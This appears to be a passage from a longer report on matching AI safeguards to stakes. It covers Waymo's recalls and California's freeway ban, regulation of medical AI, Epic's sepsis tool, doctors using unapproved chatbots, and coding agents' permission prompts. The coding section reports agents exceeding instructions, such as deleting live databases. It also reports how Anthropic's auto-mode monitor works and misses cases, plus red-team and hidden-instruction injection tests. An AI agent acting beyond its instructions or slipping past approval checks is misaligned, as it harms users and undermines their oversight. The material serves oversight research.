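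On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled and blocked streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists this among several failures. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived together that some answers came late. This was a common-cause failure of a human check that worked well enough when cars needed help one at a time. Waymo suspended the service overnight, then gave the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

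Other shared flaws have led to recalls.

| Flaw | Waymo's correction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed stopped school buses | Updated the fleet by November 2025 | NHTSA found that most reported incidents came after the update |
| Cars drove into flooded roads | Changed operations on 20 April 2026, the day of the incident in its recall report | Paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because of flooded streets |
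| Cars entered freeway construction zones | Updated all freeway-capable cars by 29 June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
| Cars forgot police hand signals | Finished an update on 6 November 2026, six months after a crash | Too recent to judge |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the school-bus flaw let cars that had stopped correctly set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children might be crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most incidents came after the update, but Waymo's cars also drove much further in the following year, so the update may have helped even though it clearly didn't solve the problem.

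Waymo responded quickly when its cars drove into construction zones, but its first response did not prevent further failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. Waymo's safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, started updating the cars on 16 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

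Shared software spreads a flaw, but it also makes correction much faster, since a company can't retrain thousands of human drivers in two weeks. But the same cars then entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 6 November a car also tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 19 November Waymo filed recalls for the closed-lane and hand-signal problems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars affected at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

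Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or injury. Even if the same was true of the 13 entries in April and May, 24 harmless entries would show only that the chance of a collision is probably below about 12% per entry, and that limit is too high to reassure people repairing a freeway. Waymo's best safety figures come from a published comparison that excludes freeways, where California found the hazard, because the cars have driven too few miles on them.

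The hand-signal flaw caused a crash on 8 May. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into another vehicle. Waymo started sending out the correction in mid-September, so for four months after the crash any of its cars could have made the same mistake.

### Rules and competition in 2026

California approved rules in April 2026 that give officials better ways to deal with a whole fleet. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can order a company to have its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, which would help in a flood or a large fire. The police can now cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

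Each testing phase requires only 50,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in about two hours. If a new company drives that far without an injury crash, then by the rule of three we can conclude only that its cars probably have fewer than one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one per 265,000 miles. A car could therefore be far more dangerous than a human driver and still finish the phase without an injury crash, so the state has to rely heavily on the company's safety case. The same rules opened California's roads to self-driving heavy trucks, which must drive ten times as far in each phase.

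Federal regulators don't approve a robotaxi before it carries passengers. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. In 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents, which probably makes the data easier to use. But companies still don't have to report their mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

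Tesla's rollout suggests that companies follow the stages more because permits require them than out of caution. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas had no permit system for driverless cars. An employee rode in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 Tesla began removing these employees from some cars. In California, where its permit allowed testing only with a driver, Tesla started its ride service with a person at the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, one day after it launched in Austin.

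Waymo has also expanded faster, from five cities in November 2025 to 15 a year later, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It still begins with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Faster growth doesn't prove competitive pressure, since a company with a good record has reason to expand and has learned from earlier cities. The freeway service is more worrying. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo widened its California service area in August, soon after resuming freeway trips. Within about two months, its cars were entering closed lanes again.

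This time the DMV, rather than Waymo, decides when the company's cars are ready for California's freeways. It wants evidence that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, which California's order didn't cover.

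## Medical AI: graded approval and unapproved chatbots

California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways because Waymo needs a permit to run them. Medical regulators have similar power over AI products that companies sell for diagnosis or treatment, but very little over a doctor who types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT.

### What each class of device must prove

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as FDA's *Regulatory Controls* explains.

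| Class | Risk | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate | General controls, such as registering the product, following good manufacturing practice and reporting injuries |
| II | Moderate to high | General controls, plus special controls for that type of device, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale |
| III | High | General controls, plus premarket approval |

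A manual toothbrush is in class I. Class III includes devices that keep patients alive and other devices whose risks are too great for the lesser controls to manage.

To get premarket approval, the maker must give the FDA valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* calls this the most stringent type of application. Most class II devices reach the market through the much easier 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device has no such predecessor, so it starts in class III by default. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification, which creates a new category that later products can join through 510(k).

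Almost all FDA-authorized medical AI takes the easier route, 510(k) clearance. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorizations of AI devices up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo decisions and 21 were premarket approvals. Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of all authorizations were in radiology, where a doctor usually also looks at the scan.

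A 510(k) clearance doesn't require the maker to test the product on patients before selling it. Resemblance to an older product seems enough for a slightly better scanner, but it proves little when the new part is the AI. Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced many AI devices back to predecessors without AI. A single De Novo review can also support many lighter reviews. Twenty-two De Novo decisions created categories in which companies later obtained 181 clearances.

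Few makers have shown that their products improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally, while 28 measured accuracy or some other substitute. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary left out. They attribute the shortage of trials partly to money, since investors in start-ups reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and trials are slow and may go badly. The 510(k) process does little to counter this competitive pressure.

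### What the recalls show

After a device is sold, regulators and makers can still correct a fault through a recall, which for software often means an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

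The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. That is plausible, but public companies may also sell more units and have better systems for noticing faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

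The link with validation looks weaker in a later analysis. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43, half of those within about 15 months of authorization. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. But after adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the first-year chance of recall for a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6–16.8% and 1.2–12.7%, largely overlap.

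Hardware mattered more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, so some of these recalls probably had little to do with AI. Both studies drew on the FDA's list as it stood in 2024, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

A recall rate of 5% or 6% may understate how many products have errors, because a product is recalled only if somebody notices one. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls by cause rather than by how badly a patient could be hurt, so we can't tell from their figures whether severe errors escape correction more often than mild ones. Correction can also be slow. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

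### The Epic sepsis tool

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so early treatment is crucial. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software keeps patient records in many American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan then led an outside test, which *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarizes. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Given a random patient who developed sepsis and a random patient who didn't, it would score the first higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. These figures imply that about 65 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis.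 The model flagged 180 patients, including about 22 of those with sepsis, and missed the other 43 or so.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same lead researcher, suggests some reasons. One is that the model used antibiotics as a warning sign, so a patient's score went up when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them. The model could therefore look accurate on old records while flagging cases that doctors already suspected.

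In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it beat the original at all of them. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7–14% for the original. The new version still gave about three to seven false alerts for each true one. So many false alerts can weaken human checks, because staff learn to dismiss them.

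The cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could easily miss patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Each hospital therefore has to run its own test, but Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly install such tools without one. The problem is not limited to sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic tools and found that they generally did worse in real use than Epic had reported.

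The correction has been slow to spread. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis tool as evidence that adoption is slow, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had checked it. It is also a poor example for their point about complex models, because the version that failed was a simple regression and its more complex replacement works better. In 2024, when another company, Prenosis, announced the first FDA authorization of an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, hospitals had been using Epic's for six years.

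Doctors and nurses also look for sepsis themselves, so they may catch a case even when the model fails to alert them. None of these studies shows how many patients the original model harmed, if any.

### Europe's high-risk class, and its delay

The European Union's AI Act extends graded regulation from medical devices to AI in general. It grades a system mainly by its use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk uses and few or no duties on most others. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that products that work in much the same way can therefore face very different rules. An AI agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes sales emails mainly has to meet transparency rules.

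The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep logs and give users clear information. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. Medical AI usually counts as high-risk because of product law. This happens when the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device rules already require an outside body to assess it before sale.

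These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into specifications that a company could follow and an assessor could check. Nannini and colleagues report that most of the main standards were still unpublished working drafts in early 2026 and were due to be finished at the end of the year. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a 2026 review, found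 that medical companies also faced slow and expensive clinical validation, and that it was unclear who was responsible for what when device law, clinical trial law and the AI Act all applied to the same study.

Digital-rights groups such as EDRi attacked the wider package as a rollback of people's protections, and the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. A particularly strong objection is that a later start lets more systems avoid the duties permanently, because most high-risk systems on sale before the duties begin are exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. Companies had also known the Act's basic requirements since 2024 and could have started work on risk management and logging without waiting for the standards.

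The delay probably does less damage for medical devices, because they still have to pass the older device assessment. It may matter more for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. In early 2026 the EU's AI Office had still not published any guidance specifically about agents.

### Doctors and general chatbots

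American and European regulation both depend heavily on what a maker intends its product to do. A company that sells software to diagnose pneumonia is selling a medical device. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so nobody assessed it as a device before doctors began asking it about pneumonia. Their use of it is a novel deployment, with the same stakes that put diagnostic software into a regulated class.

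*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors in Sweden. Some mentioned, without being asked, that they used AI tools that neither regulators nor their employers had approved, mostly ChatGPT on their own devices through personal accounts. The researchers call this "shadow AI" because managers may not know about it and nobody monitors the results.

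Much of this use was for paperwork or study, such as looking up recent research or turning a radiology report into a letter a patient could understand. But doctors also used ChatGPT to help make diagnoses. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible conditions. Others used it for rare diseases or symptoms that were hard to interpret. One doctor worried that younger colleagues would rely on AI instead of developing clinical experience, and might eventually be unable to decide without it.

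The survey can't show how common any of this is, because it included only doctors who already used some form of AI at work, and the researchers counted the purposes they used it for, not the number of doctors. The responses are also older than the publication date suggests. The doctors answered between December 2023 and January 2024, when chatbots were much less capable.

American surveys give percentages, but they are hard to compare. *Doctors are some of the biggest AI users* (2026), a consultant's column in *Medical Economics*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which more than 80% of doctors said they used AI daily. The column lists writing up visits, summarizing research, drafting replies to patients and helping with diagnosis as common uses, but doesn't give separate figures for each. An earlier survey by the association did, and in 2024 about 12% of doctors said they used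 a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The 80% figure doesn't measure how many doctors let AI influence treatment, and the 12% figure is two years old and could now be far too low.

### Software that the FDA leaves alone

The FDA also doesn't review some AI made specifically for doctors. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the agency regulates only some health care AI as medical devices, and that it is trying to balance this oversight with access to low-risk products.

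Under a 2016 law, software that advises a doctor is exempt from the device rules if it doesn't analyse scans or similar signals and the doctor can review the basis for its advice instead of simply relying on it. The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. In January 2026 the agency said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

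This is sensible for a program that applies a well-known guideline, since padding the list with bad options would help nobody. But the exemption is circular in the same way as Boeing's classification of MCAS, because whether the software needs any assessment depends on the doctor's review. If doctors stop reading the explanations because the advice is usually right, the software remains exempt without the review that justified the exemption.

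Utah is letting AI make some medical decisions without a doctor's approval. In January 2026 the state began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. The trial excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handles that class by itself. The American Medical Association advises against letting AI operate without oversight by a human professional, according to Healthcare Brew.

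The trial is a fair example of safeguards scaled to stakes. The list of drugs limits the harm that one error can do, and the AI must qualify to work independently in each drug class separately. The 250 reviews are the weaker part. By the rule of three, if doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the rate is probably below 1.2%. The AI could therefore still make about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals in that class. The number of reviews is also the same for every class, although a wrong renewal does much more harm with some drugs than with others.

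### Is adoption slow where safety matters?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that safety greatly slows the adoption of AI in highly consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied in 2025, and doctors' use of chatbots became a test case in the dispute.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong products. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff. Each step gave a cautious person a chance to object. A doctor can start using a chatbot in a minute, without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one co-author, a doctor in the San Francisco area, says this matches what he sees among colleagues.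 It also points out that some patients skip the doctor and ask the chatbot directly. On this view, the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads, so we can infer little about its spread from how cautious hospitals are.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields. For example, surveys of doctors who "use AI" include those who only have it transcribe their notes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that asking AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis is more serious, but they consider it justified because even an unreliable AI can be very good at pointing out errors. They also think malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation will stop most doctors from handing decisions to ChatGPT.

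The gap between 76% and 12% probably comes from counting different things. A doctor who checks a drug interaction on ChatGPT has used it for a clinical decision but might not call that a second opinion on a diagnosis.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unreliable second opinion can be useful, as long as the doctor forms a view first. Checking a false concern takes the doctor a few minutes, and catching a real problem may save the patient. But several of the Swedish doctors asked ChatGPT about rare diseases and symptoms they couldn't interpret. In those cases, the doctor may have no firm view for the AI to check and is less likely to notice a wrong answer. The hardest cases could therefore get the weakest human review, which would weaken the argument that extra caution in high-stakes settings makes up for AI errors.

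The protections they list also look weaker for chatbots than for approved devices. Device regulation hardly covers a doctor's private use of ChatGPT, as the Swedish survey shows. Malpractice law gives doctors a good reason to be careful, but it generally applies after an injury, and a patient can't sue over a chatbot's mistake without knowing that the doctor consulted one.

On balance, the medical evidence favours the AI Futures Project's view of how AI spreads. Doctors adopted chatbots without waiting for institutions, and institutions adopted Epic's high-stakes tool before anyone outside the company had tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably still right that most use is routine and that doctors make the final decision. A newer survey that separated diagnosis and treatment from paperwork would help resolve this more than another count of doctors who use AI.

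None of this evidence concerns rare catastrophes. A missed case of sepsis or bad treatment advice can kill, but usually only one patient. These separate harms can still add up. If a poor tool led to one avoidable death a year in each of 700 hospitals, the yearly death toll would be about twice that of the two 737 MAX crashes combined, but no single event would prompt an investigation.

The closest medical equivalent to a fleet-wide failure would be a flaw in a chatbot that a large share of doctors consult. If an update made it recommend a dangerous dose of a common drug, doctors in hundreds of hospitals could receive the same bad advice in the same week. Pharmacists who checked the prescriptions with the same model might miss the error too. The maker of an approved device has to report serious injuries linked to it, but when a doctor consults a chatbot on their own phone, the hospital may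 have no record of it.

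## Coding agents: whether people check dangerous actions more closely

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, for example to test a program or update a database. Many pause before a risky command so that the user can approve or refuse it. Unlike a doctor's private use of ChatGPT, this work leaves a detailed record, and the agents' makers can count how often people refuse. Coding agents therefore offer some of the best data on whether people check dangerous actions more closely.

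### How permission prompts work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before every file change and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system that can do almost anything the user could do. The user can approve the command, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands like it.

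These approval prompts adjust only roughly to how much harm a command could do. A command that deletes a temporary folder produces the same kind of prompt as one that deletes a company's customer records, and the user has to tell the two apart. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

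Developers see so many approval prompts that accepting them becomes a habit. Engineers call this approval fatigue, and it is a form of automation creep that happens over minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases users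 had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough to judge.

### What a million actions show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) by agents that its customers built on its models. About half the calls involved software engineering. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rated each call's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10.

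About 80% of the actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. When Anthropic grouped similar actions, few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy.

This mildly supports the reply from extra caution, since it suggests that people rarely let agents do dangerous things unsupervised. But few actions scored high on risk at all, so few could have scored high on both risk and autonomy. The ratings are also uncertain. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share of actions with human involvement is probably below 73%. It gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading an average risk of only 2.2, which may be fair if the trades were simulated, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they were. Some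 of the riskiest groups of actions were probably safety tests.

The averages also don't show how often people checked irreversible actions, which matter most here. These made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions, so the overall figure of 73% would hardly change whether people checked nearly all of them or very few.

People were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions in complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). These figures compare tasks by complexity rather than by stakes, so they don't necessarily contradict the reply, although they appear to. A one-line change to a live payment system can stop a company's sales, while a compiler written on an isolated machine can't hurt anyone. Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in complex tasks because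 approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because experienced users, who supervise less closely, may bring the harder tasks.

In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between one user message and the next. Anthropic thinks users are replacing approval with active monitoring.

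That may well be how skilled people supervise a capable assistant, but monitoring works much better for some errors than others. A developer who sees the agent taking a bad approach can stop it and lose only ten minutes' work, but a command that wipes a database may finish before anyone has read it. The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people catch more dangerous actions, because the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

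### What people say they check, and what they approve

Developers say they take more care when more is at stake. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrative control. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully in general, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

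In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so people were somewhat more careful with secrets. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported less checking than the others for six of the seven types of action.

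This result directly challenges the idea that high stakes bring more scrutiny, although the survey can't show the reason for it. Developers of safety-critical systems may use agents more, or work in test environments where a bad command does little damage. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits. Still, the researchers looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other safeguards, and found none.

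Developers who reviewed an agent's code closely were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer can read every line of the finished program without learning that the agent copied a password to the wrong place while writing it. Developers who inspected a list of the exact changes, however, approved four types of action less casually, including destructive commands, perhaps because they had something concrete to read.

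In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed what people did instead of asking them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94% of the actions the tasks required.

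The participants did distinguish between risks. When the assistant wanted to phone the airport to confirm a flight, 88% approved, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Their distinctions were fairly coarse, however. Of the 34 participants, 12 approved a $12 travel insurance purchase, and the same number approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet. If their scrutiny had closely tracked irreversibility, fewer would have approved the deletion. The results are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and they had nothing real to lose.

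Another group set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, publishing and deleting. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or have the assistant ask, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. A company could cite those rules as proof that people controlled every risky category, even though most of the unrequested actions went ahead.

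### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check, called auto mode, would replace most permission prompts by default for individual subscribers and small teams. The company supported the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

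The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure to refuse dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

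Anthropic also reports how often one reviewer caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check alone let 116 commands through. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped only six of them. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Correlated errors cause the same problem when one AI model reviews another.

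These results come from Anthropic, which is defending a change that also makes its product more attractive. It says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program). The change that helps Anthropic compete may also be the safer one, but the company would have reason to say so even if it weren't.

The more important limitation is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. They worked in a test environment on somebody else's project and were paid whether or not they read the prompts. A developer whose own customer records are on the machine might read far more closely. Every planted command was also clearly dangerous, so we can't compare how people handled severe and minor risks. The experiment shows that people with little at stake barely read permission prompts, but the reply depends on whether people pay more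 attention when the stakes are real, which the experiment didn't test.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use don't settle this either. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do object to some requests. Users see a plan once, in plain language, before they are tired of approving prompts. But they can reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

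Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is useful because it involves real work, but users chose their own mode. Careful developers may keep manual approval for their most dangerous projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate of serious harm there would look lower even if auto mode prevented no harm. Anthropic could help show whether people check dangerous actions more closely by reporting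 how often they refuse real commands at each level of severity.

### How well the automated check works

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions more closely when they could do more harm, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can read files and edit code within its project without a check, because developers can restore earlier versions of their code. A separate model checks most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve an action. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletions, changes to live systems and sending private data outside the company. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to ask the user.

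This check is closer to a safeguard scaled to the stakes than a prompt for every command is. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by employees' agents. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Users know what they meant, so an attentive user has an advantage here that the model can't gain by getting better at detecting danger.

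Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research showed where the check failed, and after Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files could take over the agent. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each on three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so nearly all of the protection seems to have come from the models rather than auto mode.

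Independent researchers have found more failures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the right answer depends on what the user meant. In a summary of such work, Yan notes that automated systems missed some cases they should have referred to a person.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared six existing systems, including auto mode, on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8–21.2% of tasks, depending on the system. The researchers think this is partly because most approvers judge only the text of a command, although its effects depend on the files present when it runs. Their own system first runs each command in an isolated copy, examines what changed, and restores the original state if the result looks harmful. It cut the rate to 6.7%. They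 were promoting that system, and they ran auto mode with other companies' models, so their figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells. But making a command reversible before judging it is promising, because the reviewer no longer has to predict what the command will do.

Simon Willison, a software developer who has written extensively about attacks on AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands. In his comment on Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm, a limit that works even when every reviewer is wrong.

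### When agents damaged live systems

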